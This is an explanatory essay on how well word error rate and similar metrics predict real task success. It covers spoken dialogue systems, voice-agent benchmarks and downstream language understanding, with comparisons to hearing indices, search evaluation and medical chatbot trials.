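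*DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) applied PARADISE to the same data collections and explained 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001. In 2001, the weights were −0.44 for task length, 0.32 for task completion and only −0.17 for the share of utterances with a recognition error.

Sanders and Le also tested whether errors in important words, such as airlines, days and numbers, predicted success better than ordinary WER. These errors were not a better predictor on the 2000 calls. The weighted and ordinary error rates were so closely correlated (R² of 0.91) that the data could hardly separate them. Sanders and Le also offer the explanation that a caller who tries to correct a wrong city needs the system to recognise the correction too.

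### Eight systems with the same error rate

Sanders and Le then selected calls from each system so that the average WER was about 21% for all eight. Task completion still differed, and by their estimates the difference was significant for 26 of the 28 pairs of systems, although they warn that the usual tests don't quite fit this comparison.

This violates Prentice's condition, because the chance of success at a given average WER depended on the system. A developer who used WER to choose among these systems could easily have picked a worse one. But the systems differed in much more than their recognisers. Sanders and Le attribute the differences to how well each system understood callers, repaired misunderstandings and handled changes of mind. The comparison therefore doesn't show that WER would mislead a developer who replaced only the recogniser.

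Selecting calls by WER may also mean comparing one system's difficult callers with another's easy ones. A call with a WER of 21% is a bad one for a system with an excellent recogniser, perhaps from someone with a poor phone line, but it may be one of the better calls for a system with a weak recogniser. Prentice's condition fails in either case, but the size of the differences doesn't measure the dialogue design alone.

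### Would sixteen dialogues reveal this effect?

Schneider and colleagues found no significant correlation between WER and performance in their map-task study of 16 dialogues. If the true correlation were 0.35 in size, as in the Communicator calls of 2000, a study of this size would reach significance only about 26% of the time. Fisher's transformation turns 0.35 into 0.365, and the standard error is 1/√13, or 0.277, so the expected result is 1.32 standard errors from zero, while significance requires 1.96. The study would need about 62 dialogues for an 80% chance of reaching significance.

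Even this may be an overestimate, because WER in the map-task dialogues ranged only from 11% to 48%. If its standard deviation was half that in the Communicator calls, the formula that adjusts for a narrow range gives an expected correlation of about 0.18. A study of 16 dialogues would detect a correlation that small about one time in ten.

The map-task result is therefore compatible with the Communicator result, and its confidence interval for route scores includes −0.35. But the true correlation could also be zero, so this doesn't show that WER predicted success in the map task. The followers were people, who may recover from errors better than the programs of 2000 did.

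Small numbers are a less convincing explanation for Favre and colleagues' meeting study. It had only 15 data points, but each was an average over about 16 people or more, which removes much of the luck in individual results. Suppose WER explained 12% of the variation in individual scores and the other 88% was independent from person to person. Averaging over 16 people would shrink the 88 to 5.5, and the correlation would rise to

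$$\sqrt{\frac{12}{12+5.5}} \approx 0.83$$

A true correlation that strong is well outside the study's interval of about −0.50 to 0.52. Differences in difficulty between the three meetings would lower the expected figure, because they don't average out in the same way. Still, the different result is more likely due to the task itself, or to participants' access to the video, than to chance.

### Voice agents built on language models

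The Communicator systems couldn't reason about a garbled sentence as a large language model can, so WER may matter less to callers now. PolyAI, a company that sells voice agents for customer service, analysed about 25,000 of its own calls, with more than 100,000 turns by callers. It presented the results in 2026 in an episode of its podcast, PolyAI's *Is word error rate just a vanity metric?*

The analysis used no hand-made transcripts. The reference was the text on which two audio language models agreed after processing the whole conversation. Measured against it, WER was 6.4% in English and 8.8% in Spanish. Another language model then sorted the faulty transcripts into three classes:

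- harmless, such as a missing "um"
- changed in meaning, but in a way that the agent could work out from context or ask about
- critical, such as a wrong digit in a phone number

At least 28% were harmless and about half were critical.

PolyAI compared these errors with PolyScore, its own automatic rating of conversation quality and task success in calls. Harmless errors explained less than 1% of the variation in conversation quality. As errors of the other two classes accumulated, quality fell and more calls went to human staff, but task success barely changed. Oliver Shoulson, who ran the analysis, concluded that errors cause callers "a little bit of friction" but that callers still get what they want.

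The first result is nearly true by definition, because the language model classified errors as harmless when they didn't change the meaning. It also doesn't test WER as a whole, because WER counts the critical errors too.

The flat success rate depends on what PolyAI counts as success. According to PolyAI's July 2026 release notes, an agent that tells a caller how to finish the task on a website scores the same as one that finishes it during the call. If a struggling agent transfers the caller to a person, PolyAI lowers the agent's quality score instead of its task success. If the same rules applied to the calls in the analysis, an agent could mishear an account number and transfer the call without any loss of task success. Only tens of calls had three or more meaning-changing errors, so the data also provide little evidence about the effect of multiple errors in a call.

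PolyAI sells voice agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they recover from mishearing. Still, its advice that buyers should measure success on their own calls may well be sound.

Independent studies from 2026 support part of Shoulson's account. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests how well voice agents collect details from simulated callers. When the callers mispronounced things, success fell by only half a percentage point, but requests to spell something rose by 24 points and calls took 26 seconds longer, which is the friction Shoulson described.

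But transcription errors caused many failures. In the same study, reviewers attributed 81 failed calls to the agent and blamed transcription for 42 of them. Success also fell as callers had to give more details, roughly as it would if the agent got each detail right 77% of the time. At that rate, the agent would get two details right in 59% of calls and three in 46%.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar trouble in telecom and retail conversations. Recognisers often got phone numbers wrong even when callers gave them in the requested format, which led to repeated prompts and more transfers to staff. Some callers failed even after spelling out their names. A language model can often guess a missing "yes" from the rest of the sentence, but it can't infer a missing digit of a phone number from the conversation. Whether success stays flat therefore depends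 on how many callers have to give such details.

In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between systems' accuracy in transcribing names and codes and their rate of task completion. This is far stronger than the Communicator correlation, but it compares system averages instead of single calls and leaves out most of the words that WER counts. The reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to about seven systems, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.99.

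### Noisy lines and difficult trips

The correlations from call records do not show that recognition errors caused the failures. Shoulson describes a caller driving at 70 miles an hour with loud music on. The noise garbles the transcript, but it may also stop the caller from hearing the agent's questions.

Hard tasks can have the same effect. The Communicator trips with the lowest performance in 2000 involved small or remote airports, whose names a recogniser may well get wrong. If this kind of difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with WER and −0.6 with success, then even if recognition errors do no harm, WER and success will have a correlation of 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36, which is as strong as the correlation in the Communicator calls.

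Callers also differ. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recognisers on spoken US street names, and on average the recognisers got 44% of them wrong. The resulting errors in routing distance were twice as large for non-native speakers of English as for native speakers. In a call log, non-native speakers might have both more recognition errors and more trouble following the system's replies. The Communicator calls of 2001 included some non-native speakers.

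Call records can also understate the harm done by recognition errors. Sanders and Le suggest that callers whom recognisers often misunderstand may be used to it and so more tolerant, which would weaken the link between WER and satisfaction. Nikola Mrkšić, PolyAI's chief executive, notes that callers who stay on the line through several errors tend to be committed to finishing. Callers who hang up after the first error are never counted among those who had three, so the success rate for calls with three errors may be misleadingly high.

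An analyst can reduce these problems by comparing calls from the same person about similar trips, which the 2000 design would have allowed to some extent. Assigning the conditions is better. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* reports a 1996 experiment in which 16 people used the same system by voice and by keyboard. All seven failed attempts used speech. In four of them, the system proposed an inefficient route and recognition errors turned the user's rejection into an acceptance. Because everyone used both methods, differences between users probably don't explain why only speech attempts failed, although people may also phrase things differently when they type.

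Another option is to add noise to the same recordings. *RealWebAssist* (2025) did this with users' spoken instructions to a program that operates websites. When WER rose from 1.4% to 28.1%, the program's task success rate fell by 1.9 percentage points from about 8.4%, a loss of more than a fifth of its successes. The instructions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

A company with live callers could randomly assign each call to one of two recognisers and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Noisy lines and difficult trips would then affect both groups about equally, so any reliable difference in success would be due to the recogniser. The cause might still be the recogniser's speed or confidence scores rather than its word error rate.

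## When software, not a person, uses the transcript

In most dialogue systems, a program reads the transcript. The strongest objection to validating word error rate (WER) against human performance is therefore that a developer needs to know whether the program books the right flight, not whether a clerk could using the same transcript. Testing the program is also faster than testing people, because a developer can rerun it on thousands of transcripts overnight.

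### A worse transcript that software understood better

Taking the program as the criterion doesn't rescue WER. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, had a program interpret 469 spoken requests for air-travel information. It had to identify the type of request, such as flights or ground transport, and fill in slots such as the city. They tried two recognisers, each with an ordinary language model and with one built for the task:

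| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Wrong request type | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Task-trained | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Slower, trained on air-travel speech | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Slower, trained on air-travel speech | Task-trained | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

In a recogniser of this period, the language model was a fairly simple table of probabilities that helped choose between words that sound alike. The ordinary model had learned which words tend to follow which from 5,798 sentences, and it treated every word as equally important. The other model had learned from about 1,700 sentences in which people had marked the request type and the slots, and it was trained to make those marked meanings probable. It used ready-made grammars for things like dates and airport names, so only a plausible value could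 fill a slot. It had little data for the words around the slots, and it often got them wrong.

The task-trained model therefore made more errors, but in places where they did less harm. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which the program still interpreted correctly. The ordinary model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

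The result has several limits. With the commercial recogniser, the number of requests assigned to the wrong type fell from about 37 to 26, and Wang, Acero and Chelba report no significance test. The gain in slots nearly disappeared with the better recogniser. The program also interpreted the transcripts with the same model that helped to produce them, which may have made it less affected than usual by that model's mistakes. Another program, or a person, might have gained less.

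*Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tests language models that correct transcripts of speech impaired by poor muscle control. One model raised the word error rate (WER) but improved software's ability to identify requests and fill slots.

### How many errors software tolerates

Recognition errors barely affect some programs. In the late 1990s, the US standards institute NIST ran contests at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in which programs searched automatic transcripts of news broadcasts. *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track*, by Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees, reports that in 1998 four programs each searched nine sets of transcripts of the same broadcasts. The average correlation between WER and search quality was 0.87 in magnitude. The error rate for names of people, places and organisations correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.91.

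But search quality fell only slightly as WER rose. In the following year's contest, which used 557 hours of audio, ten extra points of WER lowered search quality by an average of only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the best programs scored about 0.55. So WER ranked the transcripts well, even though differences in WER had little effect on the searches. A developer could use the correlation to choose between two free recognisers, but would need the slope to decide whether to pay for a better one.

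Garofolo and colleagues, like Allan, attributed the tolerance to repetition. They warned that a single wrong word could be catastrophic if the program had to answer a specific question, or if the search request itself was spoken.

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested such differences with four language models. The models summarised meetings, answered questions about interviews and court cases, and labelled utterances by their function, such as "question". The researchers converted correct transcripts to synthetic speech, added echo and increasingly loud office noise, and ran a recogniser on the result. This gave transcripts with WERs of up to about 90%. (They call their software ENDow.)

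For each model and task, they looked for the lowest WER at which the score was significantly worse than with a correct transcript:

| Task | Lowest tolerance | Highest tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 7% (Llama 3) | 30% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Answering questions | 5% (Llama 3.1) | 34% (Mistral) |
| Labelling utterances | 44% (GPT-4o-mini) | 71% (Llama 3.1) |

A high tolerance can reflect poor performance. Mistral was much worse at answering questions than Llama 3.1 overall, so transcription errors had less room to lower its score. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the high figures for labelling likewise reflect models that were bad at the task. The thresholds also depend on the amount of data, because a larger test would detect smaller losses and so give a lower tolerance. Errors may therefore do harm even at a WER below 30%.

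They also used the correct transcripts to repair one kind of word at a time, and scored each repair by

$$\frac{\text{gain in task score}}{\sqrt{\text{reduction in WER}}}$$

where the gain is a share of the score with a correct transcript. If repairing names lowers WER from 40% to 36% and raises the task score by 6%, the result is 0.06/√0.04, or 0.3. They averaged this over the noise levels.

For GPT-4o-mini, repairing names scored 0.50 for summaries and 0.31 for question answering, while repairing verbs scored only 0.07 and 0.09. Repairing names was also the most effective repair for question answering in the other three models. But for labelling utterances, it helped GPT-4o-mini and lowered the other models' scores, so the most useful kind of word to repair depends on the task and the model.

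Repairing all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the worst transcripts lowered WER from about 90% to about 40%. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own summaries, it much preferred those of the repaired transcripts to those of unrepaired transcripts with a similar WER, though human judges might not have agreed.

Verbs matter more when software has to carry out a command. A summary of a long meeting can still be useful if one verb in the transcript is wrong, but software probably can't carry out a request to cancel a flight if the verb is wrong. In Wang, Su and Xiong's experiment with single edits, changing a word that indicates which command the user wants lowered accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. All seven kinds of error ranked in the same order when the experiment used a second language model.

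### Scoring the finished task

Developers who accept the objection can skip such analysis and count finished tasks. Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk2Agent* for software agents that operate a computer, keeping the agent the same and varying how it received its instructions. Across 500 combinations of task and input method, the word or character accuracy of the transcript had a correlation of only 0.22 with the agent's score.

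They then built a metric from each task's marking scheme. It lists the details that marks depend on, checks which of them survive in the transcript, and calculates the mark that a perfect agent would get. Its correlation with the agent's score was 0.47. When scores were averaged for each of the ten input methods, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.51 for transcription accuracy. But two of the ten methods were written instructions and the other eight used only two recognisers, so these averages are little help in comparing recognisers generally.

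The new metric can also be misleading. When a language model repaired technical terms in one recogniser's transcripts, the metric rose from 7.7% to 23.2% across 50 tasks, but the agent's score stayed at about 22.7%. The agent's score did rise, from 40.6% to 52.5%, on 15 tasks chosen in advance because they involved many files and other local details. An engineer who optimised this metric could still spend a lot of effort on changes that made no difference to most tasks.

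Most of the recent tests of voice agents score the whole conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had simulated callers make 278 requests about shopping, flights and phone service, then checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026 completed 31–51% of these tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text.

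Other tests are similarly strict. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) requires an agent to call exactly the right software tools with exactly the right details. *μ-Bench* (2026) scores whether an agent completes a task jointly for several users. *DuplexWorld* (2026) also checks the final state of a simulated world, and no system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any one setting.

A low score still doesn't show which part of the system failed, so Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, the audio was clear and language models could do the same task in writing. The reviewers attributed 13 of these failures to the agent's reasoning and 10 to its transcription. The other 48 failures appeared only under realistic conditions, and the reviewers attributed 16 to reasoning and 16 to transcription. Agents often couldn't get past verifying the caller's identity because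 they got names and email addresses wrong, even when callers spelled them out.

The criterion in these tests is also imperfect, because the callers are programs too. In Ray and colleagues' clear-audio group, the simulated caller caused 9 of the 43 failures. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which compared 14 voice systems, discarded 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the test. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 12% of their conversations after automatic checks detected mistakes by the simulated caller. Simulated callers are also more patient than real ones, so a high score is only indirect evidence that people will get what they want.

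### When there is no transcript

A speech-to-speech model may produce no transcript of its own, and the transcript developers get may come from a different model. OpenAI tells users of its voice models that a separate recogniser makes the transcript, which may differ from the voice model's interpretation and is only a "rough guide". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly replies about an auto accident. The WER of that transcript measures the separate recogniser, which played no part in the reply.

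OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript instead. This reduces the mismatch, but the model processes the audio again with different instructions, so the transcript still isn't a record of what the model used when it replied.

Some speech models may nevertheless produce something like a transcript internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines that put a recogniser in front of the same language model. In sorting news by topic, the speech model Ultravox agreed almost completely with its matching pipeline (a kappa of 0.93). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

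Billa also decoded words from Ultravox's last layer, and only 34% of them appeared in the correct transcript. A second copy of the language model, given only these words, still agreed with Ultravox on news topics (0.94), but hardly at all on whether a sentence was positive or negative (0.14). A very inaccurate internal transcript can therefore still be good enough for one task.

Billa tested whether the model depended on this text by erasing the information in its internal calculations that predicted the text. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0%, while erasing the same amount of random information left it at 78.9%. But accuracy also fell to 0% on the positive-or-negative task, where guessing would get about half the answers right. The erasure probably stopped the model from writing usable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model understands speech. Billa examined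 the internal calculations of only two models, both fairly small.

Speech models that work without a transcript still make recognition errors, but the errors are harder to count. In loud background chatter, these models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points of accuracy on two of Billa's tests, while the strongest pipeline lost at most 4.2 points on any comparable test.

### What a test with people adds

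The objection is right for a developer choosing a recogniser for a particular program. The developer should run the program on each recogniser's output and count the correct bookings. A study of clerks would cost more and would measure how well clerks use the transcripts, not how well the program does.

People are more useful for finding out why a program failed. If a clerk succeeds with the same transcript, the recogniser isn't the only cause of the failure. A second program's success could show the same thing, but a person may succeed even when both programs fail.

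Results from people may also stay relevant for longer, because clerks change much more slowly than models. In the written version of Ray and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 54% and GPT-5 completed 85%. A tolerable error rate measured with one model may be out of date as soon as the developer installs the next. However, if a new recogniser makes different kinds of errors, the developer may have to test the clerks again.

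Human success can make a transcript seem more informative than it is, because people also use other information. A clerk who knows that the airline has no Monday flight to Austin may guess "Boston" without help from the recogniser, and the people in Skantze's and Loth's experiments used context and confidence scores as well as the words. A developer can check for this by giving the program the same flight list, or by measuring how often clerks succeed when the city is removed from the transcript.

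Human failure also doesn't prove that the information was missing. A program can compare hundreds of alternative transcripts in moments. In the 1998 TREC contest, AT&T's program did better with a recogniser's transcripts than with human ones, because AT&T had expanded only the recogniser's transcripts with words from news articles of the same period. A clerk reading only the transcripts wouldn't have had those words.

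People and programs may also recover from errors differently. PolyAI's agents seemed to recover from many mistakes, but *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that agents often failed to recover, and needed more than one turn when they did. A clerk who hears an impossible email address might ask a different question, while a program keeps asking for the same spelling. A study in which clerks can talk to callers therefore tests the clerks' conversational skill as well as the transcript.

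### Finding the fault

Suppose a clerk and a program each try to book flights from the same 100 transcripts. Neither can question the caller, and both have the same flight list. The results might be:

| Clerk | Program | Calls | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 70 | The output was good enough for both. |
| Succeeds | Fails | 14 | The information was there, but the program misused it or lacked the clerk's background knowledge. |
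| Fails | Succeeds | 4 | The program used something the clerk couldn't, the clerk slipped, or the program guessed well. |
| Fails | Fails | 12 | The recogniser probably lost the information, unless the request was unclear to begin with. |

The program failed on 26 calls. To separate the causes, the developer runs it again on the correct transcripts of those calls. The clerk had got 14 of the 26 right. Suppose the program still fails on 9 of those 14 and now succeeds on 5. The program caused the 9 failures. In the other 5 calls, the recogniser made errors that a person could work around, so improving either the recogniser or the program might help. The clerk had also failed on the remaining 12 calls. Suppose the program now succeeds on 10 of them. The recogniser is the likely cause of those 10 failures, and the developer needs to look more closely at what the caller asked for in the other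 2.

A perfect recogniser would therefore fix 5 + 10 = 15 calls, and a program that read as well as the clerk would fix 9 + 5 = 14. The developer couldn't have learned from WER alone that the two repairs would fix about the same number of calls.

The check with correct transcripts matters because programs often fail even when the transcript is right. In Wang, Su and Xiong's test of 594 requests, the language model got 105 commands wrong with correct transcripts and 149 wrong with the best recogniser's transcripts. Up to 105 of the 149 failures might therefore have happened anyway. Transcript errors also occasionally helped. When Wang, Su and Xiong altered numbers in 210 requests, 51 correct commands became wrong, but 5 wrong ones became correct.

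One attempt per call isn't enough to fill in the table reliably, because a program may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario several times. For the median system, the share of scenarios in which it met their accuracy standard at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share in which it did so every time. The developer should therefore run the program several times on each transcript and show each transcript to several clerks.

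For a speech-to-speech model, the clerk can listen to the recording instead of reading a transcript. If the clerk succeeds and the model fails, the developer can give the model the same request in writing. Success on the written request would suggest that the model has trouble handling speech, while another failure would suggest that it can't do the task even with the right words.

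## Metrics and human performance in other fields

Word error rate (WER) tracked human performance in some speech studies, such as those on lectures and on correcting transcripts, but not in others. Studies of hearing, web search and language models have also compared metrics with human performance, and their results suggest some reasons why the speech findings differ.

### Weighting sound by what listeners need

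Telephone engineers once had to test each new line on a panel of listeners to measure how well people could understand speech over it. To avoid this, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the Articulation Index in the first half of the twentieth century. It uses a scale from 0 to 1 to estimate how much of the useful part of speech a listener can hear. Its successor, the Speech Intelligibility Index (SII), became a US standard in 1997. Audiologists use such indices to assess hearing aids, and engineers use them to design equipment such as flight helmets.

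The calculation divides sound into frequency bands. In simplified form,

$$\text{SII} = \sum_i w_i\,a_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\text{SNR}_i + 15}{30}$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of band *i* for understanding speech, and the weights add up to 1. The audibility $a_i$ depends on SNR, the number of decibels by which the speech in that band is louder than the noise. Audibility is 1 if the speech is at least 15 decibels louder than the noise, and 0 if it is at least 15 decibels quieter.

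Suppose there are only three bands, and a listener hears the same speech over the rumble of an engine and over a hiss:

| Band | Weight | Rumble: SNR | Audibility | Hiss: SNR | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | −12 dB | 0.1 | +15 dB | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | +9 dB | 0.8 | −3 dB | 0.4 |
| High | 0.3 | +12 dB | 0.9 | −3 dB | 0.4 |

The average audibility is 0.6 in both cases, but the index is 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.69 with the rumble and 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.52 with the hiss, because the hiss covers the bands that matter more. WER has the same limitation as the plain average, because it counts losing "to" and losing "Boston" as equal errors.

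The weights came from a test in which researchers filtered out parts of the frequency range and measured how many syllables listeners could still identify. The engineers ran this information-use test before they had a metric and used the results to build one.

At the same index value, people understand far more of a familiar sentence than of a list of nonsense syllables, so engineers need a separate curve for each kind of material to convert the index into a percentage of words or syllables understood. The index also relies on the assumption that the main obstacle is hearing the speech at all. This assumption is reasonable for a noisy line, but less so for software that changes the speech itself.

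### Using a recogniser instead of listeners

Developers of speech enhancement software, which removes noise from recordings, often evaluate it by running a speech recogniser on the cleaned recordings and calculating WER. A 2022 contest ranked entries partly on a recogniser's performance. WER is used differently here, as a proxy for the errors that human listeners would make.

*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested this practice by having 20 people transcribe noisy recordings, clean recordings, and noisy recordings processed by five enhancement programs. The table shows the percentage of words that the listeners and two speech recognisers got right. QuartzNet is a small, older recogniser, and Whisper Large v3 Turbo is a larger one whose training included a lot of noisy speech. The last column shows ESTOI, an automatic intelligibility index that compares the processed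 sound with clean speech, band by band.

| Recording | Listeners | Whisper | QuartzNet | ESTOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 85.6 | 94.1 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| After NCSN++M | 81.2 | 91.4 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| After SE-Mamba | 77.7 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| After StoRM | 76.7 | 85.8 | 66.2 | 73.3 |
| After SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1 | 84.7 | 62.3 | 74.2 |
| After SGMSE+ | 69.0 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 71.0 |

All five programs made the speech harder for people to understand. Whisper's ranking of the six rows matched the listeners'. QuartzNet and ESTOI showed an improvement with every program, so a developer who relied on either would have released software that made speech harder to understand.

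ESTOI's scores have a correlation of 0.62 with the listeners' accuracy across the five programs, but −0.62 when the noisy original is included. These are very few data points, but the reversal shows that a metric may be of some use for choosing between programs and still be misleading as a guide to whether to use any of them.

The recognisers trained on large amounts of noisy speech correlated with listeners at 0.93 to 0.99 across the seven conditions, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 for QuartzNet and another older type. On single recordings the correlations were closer, at 0.81 to 0.87 for the recognisers trained on noisy speech and 0.73 and 0.74 for the two older types.

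Even a good recogniser can get a misleading score if the developer calculates it carelessly. Whisper models sometimes repeat a phrase many times, which in one case produced a WER above 2,000%. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore capped WER at 100%. Without the cap, the correlation for one small Whisper model fell from 0.99 to 0.50.

A recogniser can also become too accurate to stand in for human listeners. Whisper got 94% of the words right in the noisy recordings, compared with 86% for people. If recognisers keep improving, their WER may stop reflecting noise that still troubles people. A recogniser that made no errors would give every recording the same WER, so it couldn't be used for ranking.

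### Ranking documents for people who need only one

Researchers usually score search engines without users, by running a fixed set of queries on a collection in which assessors have marked the relevant documents. The score for one query is often its average precision. At each relevant document in the results, researchers calculate the share of results so far that are relevant, then average these shares over all the relevant documents in the collection.

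If a query has two relevant documents and an engine ranks them first and fourth, its average precision for that query is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If it ranks them first and tenth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.60. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these scores over all queries.

In two early studies, each with 24 people using two search engines, people did not find significantly more documents or answer significantly more questions with the engine that had the higher mean average precision (MAP). But the engines were quite similar, with MAPs of 0.27 and 0.32 in one study and 0.27 and 0.35 in the other, and each study used only six search tasks.

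Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, controlled the quality of search results so that mean average precision (MAP) varied from 55% to 95%. They found no significant relation between MAP and how long people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak relation between MAP and how many relevant documents people found in five minutes.

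The two rankings above suggest why. The engines score 0.75 and 0.60, but both put a relevant document first, and someone who needs only one document will open that result.

Even when better search engines put more relevant documents near the top, they may save little time. Suppose each result has the same chance *p* of being relevant, and the searcher checks them in order. On average, the searcher looks at 1/*p* − 1 irrelevant results before finding a relevant one. Raising *p* from 0.55 to 0.95 cuts this from 0.82 to 0.05. At 15 seconds per irrelevant result, the saving is about 11 seconds, which differences between people and topics could easily hide.

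### A metric that matches the task

Scholer later concluded that MAP had been the wrong metric for the task. The talk *The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012) described an experiment with a simpler measure, the relevance of the first result. Thirty-seven students had to imagine that their boss urgently needed a document on some topic. The first result was irrelevant, partly relevant or highly relevant, while the relevance of the other nine stayed the same.

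The median search time was about 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 81 when it was partly relevant and 71 when it was highly relevant. The overall difference was highly significant, although the difference between irrelevant and partly relevant results was not. So the metric tracked performance once it measured something that mattered for the task.

Even so, an assessor's idea of relevance may not match the searcher's. Scholer also divided people by how strictly they judged documents. Nineteen of 38 were "generous", meaning they accepted more than half of the documents that assessors had marked irrelevant. A relevant first result saved these people only about 3 seconds, compared with 15 or 16 seconds for the others. The groups were small, and only the strictest group's saving was statistically significant. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that searchers lose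 no time by opening a document they accept, even if assessors marked it irrelevant.

MAP predicted human performance better when people needed many documents. In *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues had 56 students save as many relevant documents as they could in seven minutes per topic. For each of 56 topics, they chose the engines with the highest and lowest average precision out of three, and gave both the same interface so that students couldn't tell them apart.

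| | Worse engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to save the first one | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries per topic | 4.09 | 3.27 |

All these differences were significant, but the difference in documents saved was not significant in the quarter of topics where the engines were closest (0.02 and 0.03).

Average precision had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of relevant documents saved. A simpler measure, the share of the first 200 results that were relevant, had a correlation of 0.62. However, both correlations pool different topics. A topic with many relevant documents tends to have more of them in the first 200 results and is also easier for people, whichever engine they use. The comparison of two engines on the same topic is better evidence.

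The metric and the criterion also partly overlap. Al-Maskari and colleagues counted a saved document only if the assessors had also marked it relevant, and average precision depends on the same marks. When they counted every document students saved, the better engine still led by 5.31 to 3.96, but this result was less consistent in smaller sets of topics.

The students typed more queries with the worse engine, which partly made up for its worse results. Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, limited this by using tightly controlled search tasks and an interface with few options, and found that human performance and precision were strongly related under these conditions. They also found that people changed how they judged relevance depending on how good the results were, which can reduce the measured benefit of a better engine.

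### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

A searcher can at least see the ranking that the researcher scored. But a chatbot's answers depend on what the user types, so users may never see the answers used to calculate the model's benchmark score.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example, a randomised trial of medical advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong and what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

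When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). People who used the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group at choosing an action. They were significantly worse at naming the condition than people who used search engines, who named it more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

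In the study, people often left out important symptoms because they didn't know what information the model needed. The models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and people couldn't always tell which was which. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. One participant described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain as "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. Another described the same symptoms as a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room.

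A rough calculation shows that a better medical score might have helped these users very little. Suppose that success requires the model to identify the condition and the user to describe the symptoms well and recognise the right answer. If the model can identify the condition 94.9% of the time and users succeed 34.5% of the time, users do their part in about 36% of cases (34.5/94.9). A perfect score would then raise users' success rate by less than two percentage points. Better questions from the model might raise it far more, without changing the model's score on written scenarios.

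The trial does not show that medical benchmark scores are useless for choosing a model. Testing that would have required models with a wide range of scores, to see whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and someone who is actually ill may describe the symptoms more fully or less calmly.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out information, but the format of an evaluation can still affect their scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six more recent models on 60 written cases without human users. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time with the original prompts, but the result changed with the form of the question. Most errors overstated the urgency when cases included objective data (76 against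 34), but slightly more errors understated it than overstated it when cases gave only symptoms, as a member of the public would (103 against 94).

### When medical training helps

People with medical training may benefit more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a model. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

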